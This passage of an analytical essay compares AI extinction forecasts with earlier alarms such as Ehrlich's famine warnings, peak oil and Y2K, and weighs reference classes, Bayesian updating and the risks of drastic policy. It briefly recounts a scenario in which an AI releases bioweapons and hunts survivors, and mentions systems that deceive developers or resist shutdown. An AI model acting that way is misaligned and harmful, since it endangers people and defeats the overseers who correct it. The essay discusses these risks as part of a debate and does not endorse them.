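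Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, describes a life cycle for such alarms. Intellectuals start with a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then describe how this could happen within a decade or two, relying on looser assumptions but carefully labelling the result a model or a scenario. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the forecast without the label. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is always to leap from the claim that a disaster is possible to the claim that it is near.

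He dates the pattern to the end of the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but the war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, adds the fear of nuclear war to the comparison. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war. The Cold War ended about ten years later with almost no fighting. Mueller finds the AI alarmists "more cagey", because if they give extinction a 10 per cent chance within a decade and nothing happens, they can say they were "90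 percent right".

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI scenarios with World3 and argues that in both, charts and simulations give an old kind of prophecy an "illusory objectivity". He cites Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics, for the objection that using such numbers turns a political choice into a technical one and denies a say to people without the approved expertise. His more original charge is that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they are compiled from what engineers and executives say they want to build.

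In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) treats *AI 2027* as a doomsday prophecy with a date, and points out that the year in its title was then about six weeks away. In one of *AI 2027*'s endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors.

### Which past warnings to count

These lists mostly contain warnings that critics chose because they failed, but some entries don't belong. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 warning that another pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is the number of deaths that countries confirmed. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer to right than Lewis acknowledges.

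Other warnings were right, or led people to remove the danger. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Scientists later found a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and from 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. Landau-Taylor counts this among the problems industry solved, though governments had to make industry act.

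Some critics also compare AI risk to a different kind of alarm, the fear of new technologies. Sarah Guo, a technology investor, said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". A writer who looked for such fears found doctors who thought rail travel could drive passengers mad and New Yorkers angry about deadly overhead wires, but nobody who expected either technology to end the world.

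People worried about AI often cite Y2K as a disaster that programmers prevented, and critics cite it as a panic. Countries that made few repairs also had little trouble when 2000 began, so Y2K is best described as a real fault whose social effects the alarmists greatly exaggerated.

Behind all these lists is a reference-class argument, which estimates the chance of a new event from the share of similar past cases in which it happened. A simple version is Laplace's rule of succession. If s out of n past forecasts came true, the chance that the next one will is

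(s + 1)/(n + 2)

After eight failures and no successes, the rule gives the next forecast a 10 per cent chance of being right, the same figure that alarmed researchers give for extinction. It would take 998 failures to bring that down to 0.1 per cent. The rule favours forecasters because it starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Someone who began with a lower expectation would end with a lower figure. But eight or ten failures can't by themselves justify near-certainty that the next forecast is false. Critics who are that confident must be relying on something else, such as doubts about how an AI could kill everyone.

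The answer also depends on which cases count as similar.

| Reference class | Record |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of collapse from growth or shortage | The collapse did not come, though some of the trends were real |
| Warnings from people who build the technology | Y2K faults were real but mostly minor; nuclear weapons were as destructive as physicists feared, but no general nuclear war has followed |
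| Early forecasts of thinking machines | Decades too early |
| Recent forecasts that AI would soon stop improving | Wrong so far |

A critic can cite the first or third row, and a believer the second or fourth. Lewis considers nuclear war the only technological danger that really threatened humanity's existence. If he is right, there is already one technology that people were reasonable to fear.

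Some defenders of the AI forecast object, correctly, that no list of extinction warnings could include one that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it. This does not excuse the earlier movements, since mass famine or the collapse of industry would have left plenty of survivors to record that Ehrlich or the peak oil forecasters had been right.

One effective altruist proposed spending up to $20,000 on a dataset of past warnings, recording how rigorous each was and whether the people who raised the alarm were building the technology. If researchers chose the cases before looking up the outcomes, the dataset would be far better evidence than either side's favourite examples. Until then, the record justifies starting with a low estimate and demanding detailed arguments. Landau-Taylor largely agrees. He thinks each forecast should be assessed on its technical merits, and he accepts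 that technology's destructive power keeps growing.

### What ten safe years would show

Mueller's joke about being 90 per cent right points to a real difficulty. Suppose that one side gives a catastrophe within ten years a 10 per cent chance, the other gives it 0.1 per cent, and an observer thinks the two views equally likely to be correct. If the ten years pass safely, the chance that the first view was correct becomes

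0.9/(0.9 + 0.999) = 47.4 per cent

The observer's beliefs have hardly changed. If both sides kept repeating the same forecasts, it would take about 21 decades without a catastrophe for the observer's confidence in the first view to fall to 10 per cent. A forecaster who was more confident of catastrophe would lose much more credibility after one such decade.

| Chance of catastrophe that the first side gave | Chance that it was correct, after ten safe years |
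|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Ehrlich wrote as though disaster were nearly certain, so one decade without it was enough to refute him. Most people who fear AI are much less certain, although a few, such as Yudkowsky, are nearly sure. According to Pinker, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three but gives no dates. If so, any one decade without disaster would be only weak evidence against him.

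Forecasters who put the chance at 10 per cent may do so because they believe it, not to protect themselves. But if a forecast could still stand after two centuries of good news, the fact that it has not been disproved should not count in its favour. Its supporters need to offer shorter-term predictions that could turn out wrong.

Groups of forecasters disagree so widely that some philosophers dismiss their numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, while a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, concludes that the figures are all over the place "because we are clueless". The first estimate covered an extra century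 and included outcomes in which some people survive, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. Being clueless would not justify putting the chance at zero, though, as Lewis in effect does.

### Rising curves

Recht is right that the AI forecast resembles Ehrlich's in form, since both extend a rising curve until it ends in disaster. *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian news report by Antena 3 that summarizes a New York Times essay, also criticizes the apocalyptic style as a whole for drawing a rising line and calling it humanity's possible destiny.

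Ehrlich's population curve was fairly accurate, but he then wrongly assumed that farmers could not keep up. The AI forecast also starts with a curve that has held up well so far, but its later steps have much less evidence behind them.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander defends extrapolating from AI's past progress. In 2022, he writes, sceptics pointed out that language models could not add two trophies and one trophy, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the systems would improve exponentially, and they kept improving. Alexander also cites research in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering, so it makes sense to call one system generally more capable than another. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for expecting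 it to do so just below human ability.

That is a fair reply to anyone who expects progress to stop now, but it does not show that progress will continue. A curve that is about to flatten looks much like one that isn't, as comparisons of World3 with real data also showed.

The later steps matter more. For AI to cause extinction, companies must build systems far more capable than people, the systems must pursue aims that nobody intended, people must fail to stop them, and everyone must die as a result. If each step has a 75 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the total is

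0.75⁴ = 32 per cent

If each step has a 25 per cent chance, the combined chance is 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they happen to be close to the two panels' estimates. A moderate disagreement about each step can therefore become an enormous one about the result. The capability curve is mainly relevant to the first step. Pinker objects, in Alexander's summary, that however clever a system is, it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This objection is partly about the other steps, because experiments take time, which would give people more chances to notice and respond.

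So the parallel holds, but it tells against the steps after the curve more than against the curve itself.

### Dates that pass

Early AI researchers did make predictions that failed. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that some of the field's pioneers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that machine could only play chess.

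Peak oil forecasters whose dates passed usually named later ones, while recent AI forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, partly in response to measured progress. One would expect such revisions from people who are estimating something, so the parallel with prophecies that are postponed each time they fail is weak for forecasts of AI capabilities.

*AI 2027* will soon provide a small test. Its writers chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AI that could match people generally to arrive. Their medians, the years by which each thought the chance reached one half, ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor sees their later note about this as a typical qualification that readers miss. The original included the same point in a footnote, but the writers chose a title that gives only 2027. If 2027 passes without such a system, their forecast will have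 lost some credibility but not failed. If 2032 also passes without one, all their medians will have passed, and a new date would deserve much more suspicion.

Nobody can yet say how the AI risk movement would revise its forecast after a failed prediction, because no widely shared date for the catastrophe has arrived.

### Members and patrons

Peakists and readers of AI risk forums were mostly educated men who found the forecast online. The parallel holds except in age, as most peakists were middle-aged and most AI recruits are around 30. This similarity has little to do with whether either forecast is true. A group of similar people may share blind spots, and programmers may overrate what intelligence alone can achieve, but an outsider still has to find the mistake in the forecast.

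Moderates and doomers also share forums in both the peak oil and AI risk movements. *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who expect human-level AI soon rely on stories and improvised models. Its writer doesn't consider AI risk an important cause, but posted where many people who do would read it. The Oil Drum had the same mixture of sceptics and believers. Open disagreement helps a group correct its errors, so it counts slightly in the forecast's favour. It also makes a movement harder to discredit, because members can answer criticism of the doomers by pointing to the moderates. Landau-Taylor thinks serious thinkers do something similar when they lend their authority to frightening popular versions of a forecast, then fall back on their own careful versions when a predicted date passes.

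The AI warnings have more powerful backers than any of the earlier forecasts had. The Club of Rome spoke privately to heads of state, but the heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that their own products might be catastrophic. Barack Obama has called for limits on AI agents that can improve themselves, according to Antena 3. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, finds that many defence intellectuals share fears raised in *AI 2027*, such as that an AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

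These patrons don't all want the same thing. A campaigner who believes that AI could overpower governments asks for a pause, while a defence planner with the same belief may want the United States to build such AI first. Similarly, American officials who feared population growth put conditions on food aid. Powerful support therefore makes action on a forecast more likely, but doesn't make it more likely that the action will be what the forecasters hoped for.

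The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* says the new prophets of AI risk appeared just as "the bottom fell out of the market for climate alarmism". This suggests an audience that moves from one fear to the next, as some peak oil believers did when they turned to climate change. But people have written about dangerous machines for decades, so the change of fashion may explain why the public began to listen, though not where the argument came from.

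### Pensions and cellars

Household preparation is the weakest of the parallels. Peakists bought land and Y2K preparers stored food because they expected to outlive the disaster. People who expect AI to cause extinction have little reason to do the same. In the scenario that Pinker quotes, people in bunkers die too, though they are among the last.

Some believers do the opposite and stop saving. The Irish Times asked why anyone should pay into a pension if humanity might not last until the next World Cup, and GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* advised readers to keep saving and not to build bunkers. That advice holds even for someone who accepts the forecast. A pound invested for 30 years at 3 per cent above inflation grows to £2.43. If AI brings a 10 per cent chance of extinction each decade, the saver has a 73 per cent chance of living to spend the money, ignoring other causes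 of death. The expected value is then £1.77, equivalent to a safe return of 1.9 per cent a year above inflation. The lower return might persuade someone to save a little less, but a person who saves nothing has a 73 per cent chance of being poor in old age.

Private preparation offers so little protection against AI that believers who want to act must turn to research, campaigning or politics. This difference probably makes the movement more durable, though it doesn't make the forecast more credible. Peakists could grow food at home and lose touch with each other, while people who fear AI need one another and need to persuade institutions.

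### The licence for drastic action

Ehrlich's case for compulsion depended on an enormous harm on one side of the scales. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction enters the calculation, almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable. With about 8 billion people alive, suppose that the chance of extinction is only 1 per cent and that some measure would remove a tenth of it. The expected saving is

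0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 8 million lives

A government could use this reasoning to justify a war that killed 5 million people. Nobody can check either of the two small numbers, and the second might be negative, because bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war or drive AI research into secret military programmes.

This parallel holds, and it matters whether or not the AI forecast is true, because people can respond to a correct forecast with harmful measures that don't help. Most proposals about AI are milder than forced sterilisation. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would affect a few rich companies, and a government could lift it. But nobody could undo the deaths from an attack on another country's data centre, or be sure of stopping any war that followed.

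The same essay recommends the example of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. In one respect the comparison supports people who worry about AI, because the physicists did this calculation before the first test in 1945, while AI companies are building their systems without an equivalent one. If extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that standard should apply to a company's claim that its system is safe as well as to a critic's claim that it will kill everyone.

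Véliz compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008 and says they are "gambling with other people's lives more than their own". Similarly, the Indian villagers whom officials sterilised had no say in the population forecast. People can therefore object on the same grounds both to drastic measures against AI and to building it without public consent.

### Builders, money and machines

The AI forecasters include people who build the systems, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". Similarly, programmers warned about Y2K and petroleum geologists warned about peak oil. They were often right about code and oil wells but wrong to predict riots and famine. Testimony from people who build AI makes the forecast more credible on capabilities and safeguards, but it adds much less support to estimates of extinction risk.

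Recht's description of the scenarios as design documents also weakens his own comparison. Nobody was spending money to bring about the famines that Ehrlich predicted, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to build the machines that *AI 2027* describes. If the scenario is partly a plan, its account of the technology is more likely to come true than a simple extrapolation. This applies only to the capabilities and not to the deaths, because the companies don't plan to exterminate anyone, whatever Recht says about their wish to build a "machine god".

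The companies' financial interest is a better reason for suspicion. GZERO Media points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and gained from making their models sound all-powerful. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, says that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill us all. GZERO adds that the call for a slower pace also suits companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. A motive that can explain both boasting about AI's power and calling for a slowdown doesn't explain much, and it fits poorly with researchers who gave up shares to speak. Still, the companies' self-interest is a reason to give their warnings less weight.

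Salaries also make the AI risk movement more durable, though they don't make its forecast any more credible. The volunteers who ran The Oil Drum got tired and closed it, but people can spend whole careers on AI safety. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that the public had moved on from extinction to using AI for work and children's parties. AI safety researchers had not moved on, and in September the subject was back on front pages. Landau-Taylor expects people to drift away from a forecast after twenty or thirty years. Public interest in AI extinction risk faded in about three and returned within months, so it is a poor measure of whether a movement is finished.

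Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create the companies now building advanced AI. If so, his warnings brought the feared event closer, unlike those of the peak oil movement.

A more important difference is that Ehrlich and the peak oil forecasters feared shortages, which tend to provoke their own remedies. When oil became expensive, companies drilled shale and drivers bought smaller cars. AI is a technology people build, and its success attracts more investment, so the main reason those forecasts failed doesn't apply to it. This removes one ground for dismissing the AI forecast and makes it somewhat more credible, but it is not positive evidence of a catastrophe.

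People can decide not to build a dangerous artefact. No country built the cobalt bombs that physicists imagined in 1950 as a way to poison the whole Earth. Mueller quotes a New York Times editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". That is encouraging, but cobalt bombs had no commercial use. Governments did phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which had commercial uses, but only once they had found clear damage and substitutes were available.

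Researchers can also measure AI systems' capabilities before any catastrophe, which lets forecasters correct their dates. The peak oil movement had an even better measure in monthly oil production, but those figures gave very little evidence of whether society would collapse. Scores on AI tests have the same limitation, although experiments on whether systems deceive their developers or resist being switched off bear more directly on the danger. Such measurements make forecasts of capability more credible, but they will make the forecast of catastrophe more credible only if its supporters say beforehand which results would lower their estimate.

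AI has neither the known repair nor the fixed date that Y2K had. Programmers could test their Y2K repairs, but nobody has a comparable test for a machine more capable than its testers. If the danger is real, the lack of an agreed repair makes a bad outcome more likely, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. The lack of a date only makes the movement more durable. People in Dallas who had prepared for Y2K knew by breakfast on 1 January 2000 that the power was still on, whereas people who fear AI can reasonably keep worrying no matter how many days pass without a disaster.
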